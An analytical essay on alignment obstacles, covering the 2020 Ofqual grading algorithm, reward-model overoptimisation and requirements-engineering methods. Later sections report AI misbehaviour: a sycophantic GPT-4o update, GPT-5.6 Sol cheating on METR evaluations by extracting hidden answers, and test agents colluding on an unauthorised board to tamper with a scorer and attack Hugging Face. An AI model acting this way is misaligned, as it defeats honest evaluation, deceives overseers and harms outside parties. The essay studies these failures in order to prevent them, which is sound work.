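An ordinary exam serves all four goals reasonably well, because everyone sits the same paper and outsiders mark it. Without exams, the best evidence about individual pupils came from their teachers. In each subject, Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. Teachers put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% of actual results in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

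Ofqual had more confidence in the rankings because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils with one another than with an abstract standard. It therefore made teachers responsible for ranking pupils correctly and the exam boards responsible for calculating grades from the rankings. The calculation also relied on the domain assumption that a school's results in a subject would resemble its recent results once the boards had allowed for differences between that year's pupils and earlier ones.

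### How the model set a grade

For larger classes, the model used the teachers' ranking and disregarded the grades they had submitted. For each subject in each school, it predicted the share of pupils who would achieve grade k or better:

P_k = c_k + r · (q_k − p_k)

Here c_k is the share of pupils at that school who achieved it in recent years. The shares q_k and p_k are predictions for this year's pupils and the earlier ones, based on how pupils nationally with similar results in GCSEs (exams taken at about 16) do at A level. The proportion of pupils whose GCSE results are known is r, taking the lower of this year's figure and the earlier one. The school's past results therefore set the baseline, and the second term raises or lowers it if this year's class is stronger or weaker than the earlier ones.

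In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's earlier pupils had an A\*, and this year's class of 35 is slightly stronger. The predicted share is 6.7 + 0.89 · (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%, so the top three pupils in the ranking get an A\*. The next five get an A, and so on down the list. The predicted pass rate is 96.9%, so the pupil ranked 35th gets a U, whatever grade the teacher submitted. Finally, the exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries to bring each subject's national results close to a national prediction.

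In optimisation terms, the objective at school level was to minimise the mismatch between a class's grades and its predicted shares, with the ranking as a constraint. In these larger classes, a pupil's own work affected the result almost entirely through the ranking.

A hypothetical class of 25 shows how this could affect an unusually strong pupil. Her GCSE results are in the top tenth, while her 24 classmates and all the earlier pupils at her school had middling results. Nobody at the school has recently had an A\*. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth get an A\*, compared with 0.5% of those in the middling group. She therefore raises the class's predicted share of A\*s by (36.1 − 0.5)/25, or 1.4 percentage points. The model awards a first A\* only when the predicted share reaches 2%, which is half a pupil in a class of 25. Unless the final adjustment of grade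 boundaries lifts her, she gets an A at best, even if her teachers are certain she would have earned an A\*.

Pupils at improving schools had a similar problem. Ofqual considered projecting each school's recent trend forward but decided not to, because trends rarely last. In its earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools and colleges had improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason to expect trends to be unreliable in general, but ignoring them meant that the model would underestimate pupils at the few schools that really were improving.

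### Whose grades fell

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most changes were by a single grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more.

A lowered grade does not show that the pupil would have done better in the exam, since the teachers' grades were generous overall. *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (Jones and Safak, 2020) reports that when Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it predicted about 60% of grades correctly on average, which is roughly how often ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give. Ofqual's comparison assumes that teachers rank their pupils correctly. Marking errors can also affect any pupil, whereas the model's errors were most likely for pupils whose ability was out of line with their school's record. Jones and Safak point out that the model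 disproportionately harmed strong year groups at historically weak schools.

Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, based on current and past entries, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and the smallest groups received those grades unchanged. This was statistically sound, because a handful of past results cannot support a prediction. But the teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in small classes gained. In music, only 3.2% of schools had the full statistical adjustment, and the share of A grades or better was 17.5 percentage points above the national prediction. In sociology, 64.8% of schools had the full adjustment, and the share of those grades was 0.6 points above the prediction.

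Jones and Safak observe that private schools tend to have smaller classes. The share of entries at A or above rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools and from 19.8% to 21.8% at comprehensive schools, a similar proportional rise, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further-education colleges. These figures also reflect changes in who took the exams. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic group. That finding concerns averages, and BCS's *The Exam Question* (2020) argues that checking averages is a completely different exercise from checking whether many individuals will get grades a reasonable person would regard as unjust.

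Hundreds of pupils protested on 16 August. A pupil's petition against the grades gathered more than 250,000 signatures, and his lawyers had already threatened to sue. The government gave way on 17 August. The exam board AQA announced in *Summer results* (2020) that pupils would get their teachers' grade if it was higher than the calculated one. By then, as Jones and Safak note, universities had been accepting and rejecting applicants based on the calculated grades and were filling their places, so a corrected grade could come too late.

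### When no option satisfies everybody

A better algorithm could have prevented this only if the problem was an alignment obstacle rather than a goal conflict. Let X_G again be the set of feasible options that satisfy a goal G. Two critical goals conflict if each is achievable alone but no option lies in both X_G₁ and X_G₂. In that case, changing the objective function cannot help. There is an alignment obstacle if some option lies in both sets but optimising the objective leads to an option that does not. With several critical goals, the avoidability clause in the working definition must therefore apply to all of them together.

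Goals can also be compatible most of the time and conflict only in certain circumstances. Requirements engineers call a description of such circumstances a boundary condition. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, give the standard definition. For goals G₁, …, Gₙ and domain properties Dom, a statement BC is a boundary condition when

1. {Dom, BC, G₁, …, Gₙ} ⊨ false (logical inconsistency): the goals cannot all hold if BC does.
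2. Leaving out any one goal removes the inconsistency (minimality).
3. BC is not simply ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ) (non-triviality): it must say more than that the goals fail together.

Two of the goals in the A-level case fit this definition once they are stated precisely. G₁ is that the national share of entries at A or above stays within three percentage points of the previous year's 25.2%, and G₂ is that no pupil gets a lower grade than the teacher submitted. BC is that teachers put 37.7% of entries at A or above. Given BC, any method that satisfies G₂ gives at least 37.7% of entries an A or above, which breaks G₁. The regulator can still satisfy either goal alone. The model satisfied G₁ with 27.6%, and awarding the teachers' grades would satisfy G₂. If the teachers' grades had matched the previous year's results, both goals would have been achievable.

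### Automated conflict resolution

Software can already find boundary conditions in formal specifications. Carvalho and colleagues describe ACoRe as the first tool that also proposes ways to resolve the conflicts. Their example is a controller for a mine pump, which has two goals. Whenever there is methane, the pump must be off at the next moment, because it could set off an explosion. Whenever the water is high, the pump must be on at the next moment, because the mine could flood. The boundary condition is that at some moment the water is high and there is methane, so the pump would have to be both on and off at the next moment.

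ACoRe takes the goals, the domain properties and the known boundary conditions, all written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It makes small changes to the text of the goals and keeps the versions that score well on four measures:

- whether the new goals are consistent with each other and with the domain properties;
- what fraction of the boundary conditions no longer make the goals inconsistent;
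- how few edits separate the new text from the old;
- how similar the behaviour permitted by the new goals is to the behaviour permitted by the old ones.

The search is an optimisation too, and Carvalho and colleagues compare several algorithms for it, including two that combine and mutate candidate specifications. They tested ACoRe on 25 specifications from the literature, and it found resolutions for all of them. Engineers had written eight repairs by hand for some of these specifications, and the two algorithms that combine and mutate candidates closely matched three of those repairs.

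For the mine, ACoRe can produce both resolutions that engineers had proposed earlier. One requires the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The other requires it to stop only when there is methane and the water is not high. Each adds one short condition to one goal, so they are equally good by number of edits. But the first accepts a risk of flooding to prevent an explosion, and the second does the reverse. None of the four measures accounts for how many miners either event would kill.

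The formal test also has a gap, because it checks the new goals against the domain properties and the boundary condition separately. A proposal could pass both checks and still be impossible to satisfy when the boundary condition arises in that domain.

For the two A-level goals, the corresponding choice is between protecting a teacher's grade only when it fits the school's past results and letting the national distribution rise when teachers grade generously. The government chose the first on 13 August and the second on 17 August. A tool like ACoRe could usefully have set out both options in the spring, but stakeholders would still have had to choose.

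### An obstacle within the conflict

Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, later described the case as a conflict. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes him telling MPs that a "better" algorithm "would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable". He is right about the two goals above, but not about the more modest goal that some pupils had.

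BCS quotes the schools minister, Nick Gibb, as saying that nobody intended a pupil who expected an A and two Bs to get three Ds. If the critical goal is that no pupil gets a grade more than one below the teacher's, the model violated it for about 3.5% of entries. The exam boards could have met this goal by running the same calculation and then raising any grade that was too far below the teacher's. This would have preserved every teacher's ranking, although with some ties.

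Moving those entries up would have changed the national distribution only slightly. It would have raised the share of entries at or above each grade by about 0.6 percentage points on average (roughly 3.7 boundary crossings per 100 entries, spread over six boundaries). Ofqual had already accepted a rise of 2.4 points at A and above. Suppose the teacher of Ofqual's example class of 35 had given the lowest-ranked pupil a D. Changing that pupil's U to an E raises the pass rate from 97.1% to 100%, which moves it from 0.2 to 3.1 points above the prediction. This is a worse fit under the model's objective, so the model returns the U.

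For this goal, the case looks like an alignment obstacle, though this is not certain. Ofqual says it cut some grades so deeply because the school had submitted grades far above its past results. A limit on cuts would have let the most generous schools keep part of their advantage, and the conflict would return if other schools found that unacceptable. But for many pupils, losing three grades rather than one means getting no university place rather than a second-choice one.

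Judging whether a conflict between goals was unavoidable also requires asking who decided which options were feasible, and when. According to HuffPost's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*, Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, then delaying them, and had suggested calculated grades only as a third option. Either kind of exam would have provided independent evidence about each pupil and removed most of the conflict between fairness to individuals and stable standards. Exams would also have put pupils and staff at some risk of infection, and delaying them would have disrupted university entry. Both options had been removed from X, the set of feasible options, before anyone designed the model.

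### The operator and everyone affected

The operator of a system is the organisation that deploys it and sets its objective. A system is aligned with its operator if its behaviour satisfies the operator's critical goals, and socially aligned if it also satisfies those of everyone else it affects. The ambulance software is neither, because meeting the 14-minute limit was a critical goal for the managers as well as the residents. Ofqual's model came much closer to being aligned with its operator than to being socially aligned. The national grade distribution stayed fairly close to the previous year's, and the exam boards all followed the same procedure and delivered results on time.

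Operators have an obvious reason to fix software that fails by their own standards, such as by sending ambulances to the wrong places, because they lose by it. They may lose nothing when it harms someone who is neither a customer nor a voter, and that person's goals enter the objective only if the operator cares about them or the law requires it. A system can therefore become better aligned with its operator while becoming worse for other people.

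Social alignment is also harder to test, because an operator can be asked what it wants, whereas the other people affected may be numerous, scattered and unaware of the system. Some are also easy to overlook, such as the pupils who took A levels in 2019 or 2021. They would compete with the 2020 pupils for some of the same places and jobs, and Ofqual worried that inflated grades would be unfair to them. Social alignment therefore requires more than satisfying the people who complain. The government's switch to teachers' grades satisfied the protesting pupils but raised the share of entries at A or above by about 10 percentage points compared with the calculated results.

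### The objection that there is no single set of goals

All this assumes that someone could in principle list the stakeholders' goals. A critic can reply that no such list exists, because people's values conflict, change over time, and depend on who has power.

Stakeholders as a group may have no consistent preference, even when each of them knows exactly what they want. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways to award grades. The first group prefers teachers' grades, then delayed exams, then a statistical model. The second prefers delayed exams, then the model, then teachers' grades. The third prefers the model, then teachers' grades, then delayed exams. Two of the three groups prefer teachers' grades to exams, two prefer exams to the model, and two prefer the model to teachers' grades, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described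 this paradox in the eighteenth century.

Goals also change, or appear to. In Ofqual's consultation that spring, 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, and 54% agreed that statistical expectations should carry more weight than teachers' grades. Only 45% agreed with its plan to ignore schools' trends, but many of the rest had no view. A few months later, opposition forced a reversal of the policy. The respondents were not a sample of the public, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. Some probably held the same values throughout and only saw in August how the principles they had approved affected individual pupils. Either way, the consultation was a poor guide to what people would accept.

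Unequal power is the most serious difficulty for the definition of an alignment obstacle. A goal is critical if stakeholders will not accept its violation, but people without influence accept many violations because they have no choice. In March, a minister's direction made the national distribution a leading goal. In August, protests, a petition and the threat of a court case gave the pupils' goals priority. The pupils' claims were no weaker on 12 August than on 17 August. If engineers infer which goals are critical from what people successfully refuse, their list will mostly reflect who has the power to refuse. The test has to be what people would reject if they understood the consequences and could say no, and somebody must judge that on their behalf.

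### Fair procedures and stated targets

One reply is that people who disagree about goals may still agree on a fair way to choose them. Jones and Safak take this view of the A-level case, arguing that the choice of goals was a political question that should have gone through democratic scrutiny and debate before anyone implemented the model. According to BCS, Ofqual and the education department consulted on the kinds of data to use and the need to maintain standards, but not on how to combine a teacher's grade with a school's history, or what would make the result fair.

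A better procedure would show people specific outcomes. Few respondents could have worked out from a general principle that the pupil ranked last in a class of 35 might fail regardless of her work, but they could have seen it from three or four examples of such pupils. Ofqual had reason to keep some details private until teachers had submitted their grades, since a school that knew the formula might try to exploit it. But the submissions were complete in June, two months before results day. Outside experts could have helped too. The Royal Statistical Society offered independent fellows, but according to Jones and Safak, Ofqual required a five-year non-disclosure agreement.

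Fair procedures do not fully answer the objection. Someone has to decide who takes part and how to count their views, and future pupils cannot attend. Any majority vote among three or more options can also produce Condorcet's circle. But identifying critical goals is easier than producing a complete ranking, because each group only has to state what it cannot accept. In the example with three groups, the circle doesn't matter if a fourth option, perhaps the model with a limit on cuts, violates nobody's critical goal. If every option violates someone's critical goal, the stakeholders need a method for trading goals off, or an authority they accept to choose for them.

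The other reply is to test a system against goals that somebody has stated, instead of testing for alignment with people in general. The claim "this system is aligned" then becomes "this system satisfies these goals, which these people set on this date". Critics can dispute the choice of goals without disputing the test. The table applies this approach to the A-level case.

| Stated target | Who holds it | Calculated grades | Teachers' grades |
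|---|---|---|---|
| Share at A or above within 3 points of 25.2% | Regulator | met (27.6%) | violated (37.7%) |
| No grade below the teacher's | Some pupils | violated for 39.1% of entries | met |
| No grade more than one below the teacher's | Some pupils | violated for about 3.5% of entries | met |
| Same standard in every school | Schools and universities | violated where small classes kept generous grades | violated where schools differed in generosity |

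This works even if the four targets can never be combined into one, so alignment can be tested without a single coherent set of goals. The weakness is that an operator can choose an easy target. The ambulance software is perfectly aligned with "minimise the mean response time", but that does not help the farmer. A claim of alignment is therefore informative only if it also names the affected groups whose goals nobody tested. The claim also needs to be tested again when the goals change, as they did in England between March and August.

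## How stronger optimisation brings obstacles out

A system that meets its stated goals needs retesting when its optimiser becomes stronger, even if the goals and the objective stay the same. A weak optimiser mostly returns ordinary options, for which a sensible proxy tends to correlate with the goal. A strong optimiser finds the options that score highest on the proxy. These can be so rare in ordinary behaviour that they hardly affect the correlation, and some of them may be very bad.

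Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to see this in language models. The model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. Raising n makes the optimisation stronger without changing the objective.

### A correlation that breaks down at the top

Suppose the ambulance service adds a chatbot that advises people with minor injuries. Its scoring model predicts how callers would rate an answer, and callers cannot always tell when advice is wrong. The chatbot's answers fall into three kinds, each with a proxy score and a true quality score out of 10.

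| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough | 9% | 8 | 9 |
| Confident but wrong | 1% | 10 | 0 |

Over single answers, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.59, so the managers could reasonably conclude that the score works. When the chatbot draws n candidates, the chance that none of them is wrong is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that all of them are plain is 0.9ⁿ. The user gets a thorough answer in the cases between these two, so the mean quality is

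5 · 0.9ⁿ + 9 · (0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ)

| Candidates n | Mean proxy score | Mean quality | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1% |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4% |
| 16 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 15% |
| 64 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 92% |

Mean quality peaks at n = 16 candidates and then falls sharply, while the proxy score keeps rising. The chatbot can violate a critical goal well before that peak. If at most 5% of answers may be wrong, it meets the goal with five candidates but violates it with six, when mean quality is still improving. If managers tracked only mean quality and stopped at its peak, the chatbot would give wrong advice to about one caller in seven.

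Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring candidate, so the solver in this example is perfect at every n. Drawing more candidates enlarges the feasible set X. The best-scoring choices satisfy the goal with five candidates but not with six. Almost every set of six still includes an answer that isn't wrong, so the failure is avoidable and the chatbot has an alignment obstacle.

The size of a proxy's errors matters less than which answers they favour. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks them correctly, so choosing from more candidates does no harm. By contrast, in an experiment by Wahi (2026) that the paper cites, changing a prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was imitating the wording of good explanations, and it identified defects no more precisely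 than before.

A fault can go unnoticed if it appears only in rare situations, just as it can if it appears only in rare answers. *Alignment via Generalization* compares two hypothetical driving models trained to imitate people. One is better at predicting how people position a car on a wide road, where small differences are harmless, but worse at handling rare hazards. That model can still have the better average score because hazards contribute little to it.

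### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model against it. Tracking how true quality changes requires many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

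They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, and measuring the gold score R from the original model's average, they found that

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

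where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a genuine prediction.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies withstood more optimisation, as did proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but peaked at about the same KL divergence. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, saw sudden drops as networks grew, but Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes.

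Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports this explanation. Ordinary best-of-n again produced a rise and fall, but when the researchers lowered the scores of unfamiliar answers, quality kept improving as n grew. Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average on the gold score. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but choosing a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score.

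The gold model's preferences can differ from what people want, and the experiment leaves that difference out.

### Tests and extensions of the curve

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train a language model directly on preferences. With GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold standard, the formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

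*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes from such results that more optimisation systematically drives a model towards whatever its evaluator fails to measure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), however, distinguishes four mathematical possibilities: true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Its main theorem states that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true reward has at most one turning point. The paper compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

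As stated, the theorem covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose one in a million of the chatbot's answers is outstanding, with a proxy score of 11 and a quality of 10. Mean quality still peaks at n = 16 and is close to zero at n = 1,000, but it then rises again, passing 9 at about n = 2.3 million. This curve has two turning points. Mean quality can have at most one if quality itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as in the original example. The exception matters for testing, even though nobody would draw millions of answers to a question about a sprained wrist, because results at a few strengths of optimisation may not show what happens at much greater ones.

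The most direct successor to the 2022 experiment is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy has M comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most K from the original, its expected gain is at most

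σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the proportion of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how selective the policy can be. M limits how many answers it knows anything about, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit.

For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1 when n is large, so twice as much data supports about twice as many candidates. The gain grows far more slowly. If it is proportional to √log M, raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 increases the gain by about 40%.

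Aouad and colleagues' experiment covered that range. A 70-billion-parameter model provided the gold labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, but log M accounted for 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two. With noise-free labels, the results for the two larger proxies favoured √log M. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They leave tests with human preferences, and with models trained against the proxy, to later work.

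Their theorem explains why gains run out but not why they reverse. In the proof, the proxy score for each answer is its expected gold reward given the data, so an answer the data provide no information about gets only an average score. Optimising harder against this proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. Expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy gives high scores without good evidence, as trained reward models evidently do.

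### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The objective was a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in the weights can change which answer scores best, as it can with the two ambulance placements.

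The update violated a goal that OpenAI had already written down. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly and later committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, which suggests that the goal was critical. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations generally looked good and the users who tried the update in a small comparison seemed to like it. None of the evaluations it required for launch measured sycophancy.

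The case fits two clauses of the definition well, since the model's behaviour violated the goal and the failure was avoidable because OpenAI could restore the earlier version. The optimality clause is harder to establish. User approval and sycophancy appear to have risen together, but OpenAI's account includes no reward scores showing that the sycophantic model beat a less sycophantic one on the combined objective.

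OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account gives a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, may have contributed together, though each had looked beneficial alone. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse. The objective itself also changed, along with a stronger push towards user approval, so the case is weaker evidence about optimisation strength than an experiment that varies n and keeps the proxy fixed.

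### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, the proxy was a test score. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

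The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the highest figure implausible.

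The objective is to pass each task's automatic check, and the violated goal is to solve the task within its rules. That goal is critical for a test of capability because a pass obtained by cheating is no evidence of skill. A task that the model cannot solve by permitted means presents an alignment obstacle, because the model can always make an honest attempt but only cheating will pass the check. On a task that the model could have solved honestly, cheating and solving it honestly earn the same score, so meeting the goal does not lower the score (Δ = 0).

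This mixture helps explain why no way of counting cheating attempts gives a reliable time horizon. Counting them all as failures underrates the model on tasks it could have solved honestly, while any cheating that METR failed to detect would make the model look more capable than it is. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

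Cheating raised the model's score, but this doesn't explain why the model cheated. METR was testing the model, not training it, so a tendency to cheat must have come largely from earlier training, the wording of the tests, or both. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If training rewarded any solution that passed its checks, the training objective had an alignment obstacle too. If training rewarded only honest solutions and the model behaved differently under test, the case would be closer to goal misgeneralisation. Telling which happened would require knowing the tasks and rewards that OpenAI used.

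METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. A sharp drop in cheating by a later model would be hard to interpret, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

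### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents, each confined to its own computing environment, had begun using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

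Each agent's objective was to pass its tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark, as judged by an automatic scorer. The attack violated an obvious critical goal, that a test should not harm outsiders. Hugging Face did not operate the system and had no say in its objective, so the attack was a failure of social alignment as well as a failure by OpenAI's own standards.

The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and credentials. The agents could read one another's messages, so these are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about motive. The written reasoning may also omit some of what caused an agent's actions.

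Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. They therefore kept looking for ways to make their results appear legitimate, although the scorer would apparently have accepted the answers they already had.

The cheating therefore fits the definition better than the attack does. An agent that could not solve its task scored higher by cheating than by admitting failure, which would have broken no rule. But an agent that cheated without attacking Hugging Face could apparently have scored at least as well, so the actual objective did not favour the attack. The attack looked useful only because the agents misunderstood how they were scored. A clearer description of the scorer might have prevented the attack without stopping the cheating.

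The newsletter EHO Musings puts more emphasis on the tasks. It notes METR's conclusion that at least 30% of them could not be solved using the required vulnerability, and argues that the test defined success clearly but offered no satisfactory way to fail. A person in that position could have reported that the task was impossible. This complements the explanation based on the scorer, because if the objective gives no credit for such a report, cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task.

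Weak safeguards could also explain how cheating in a test became an attack on another company, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded that question from the inquiry. The inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It remains unclear whether training rewarded that behaviour.

The incident suggests that persistence can act like a larger n, because an agent that keeps trying after its first ideas fail will reach options that a less persistent agent would never consider. The main model was an internal one that the investigators called "highly persistent", and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That share alone does not show persistence caused the attack, because it also depends on how many agents ran each model and for how long. A fair comparison would give both models the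 same tasks, budget and opportunity to communicate.

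## Finding and assessing alignment obstacles before deployment

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update without requiring any test for sycophancy, so the problem reached users. Obstacle analysis is a systematic way to look for such problems earlier. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* describes it as a cycle in which engineers identify as many obstacles to each goal as they can, assess how likely and serious they are, and resolve the ones that matter. Engineers can take the first two steps before the system is built, but the standard method needs an extra step to find alignment obstacles.

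### Working backwards from a violated goal

The basic technique is called regression. Engineers negate a goal and work backwards through the domain assumptions to conditions that would make the negation true. Many critical goals have the form C ⇒ ◊T, which means that whenever C holds, T holds at some later time. The negation is

◊(C ∧ □¬T)

where □ means "at all later times". In words, C holds at some point and T never follows. Engineers then look for a condition N that T requires. Since T cannot happen without N, they can replace ¬T with ¬N, which gives the more specific obstacle ◊(C ∧ □¬N). They repeat this until they reach conditions whose likelihood they can judge.

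In the hypothetical ambulance service, C is a life-threatening call, T is an ambulance at the scene, and the deadline is 14 minutes. The regression runs as follows:

1. The negated goal is that a life-threatening call comes in and no ambulance reaches the scene in the next 14 minutes.
2. An ambulance can arrive in time only if some vehicle is within 14 minutes' drive when the call comes in. The obstacle becomes a life-threatening call from a place more than 14 minutes' drive from every vehicle.
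3. The map shows that the outlying farms are more than 14 minutes' drive from anywhere in town. The obstacle becomes a life-threatening call from one of these farms while every vehicle is in town.
4. Nothing in the domain assumptions rules this out, so it is a genuine obstacle.

Repeating the second step with a different requirement, such as the crew's need for an open road or the right address, leads to other obstacles. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that engineers can start with few written assumptions and collect more by asking experts what the target condition requires. An ambulance crew could probably name a dozen things that have to go right on the way to a farm, and the negation of each is a candidate obstacle.

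The recommended starting point is the lowest goals in the graph, which belong to single agents and are easier to break. The placement software's subgoal is to keep a free vehicle within 11 minutes' drive of everybody, and negating it quickly leads to the placement that puts every ambulance in town. However, subgoals are sufficient for their parent goal and may not be necessary. The subgoal fails if a patient is 12 minutes from the nearest free vehicle, but an ambulance that sets off within a minute still arrives within 13 minutes, which meets the parent goal. Engineers therefore have to check whether an obstacle to a subgoal also violates the critical goal above it.

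### Obstruction patterns

Repeating these derivations by hand is slow, and it is easy to make logical mistakes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore compiled a catalogue of obstruction patterns. Each pattern is a general derivation with letters in place of actual conditions. They proved each one correct once with a verification tool, so engineers only have to replace the letters with their own conditions. The table gives four patterns for a goal C ⇒ ◊T.

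| Pattern | What the goal requires | Obstacle | Ambulance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step regression | N must hold if T is to happen | N never holds | No vehicle is ever close enough |
| Milestone | M must happen before T | M never happens, or M happens and T never follows | Nobody mobilises a vehicle, or a mobilised vehicle never arrives |
| Non-persistence | P must keep holding until T | P stops holding too soon | The dispatcher diverts the vehicle on its way |
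| Starvation | T needs a resource that nobody else is using | Others keep taking the resource first | Each vehicle that becomes free goes to another caller |

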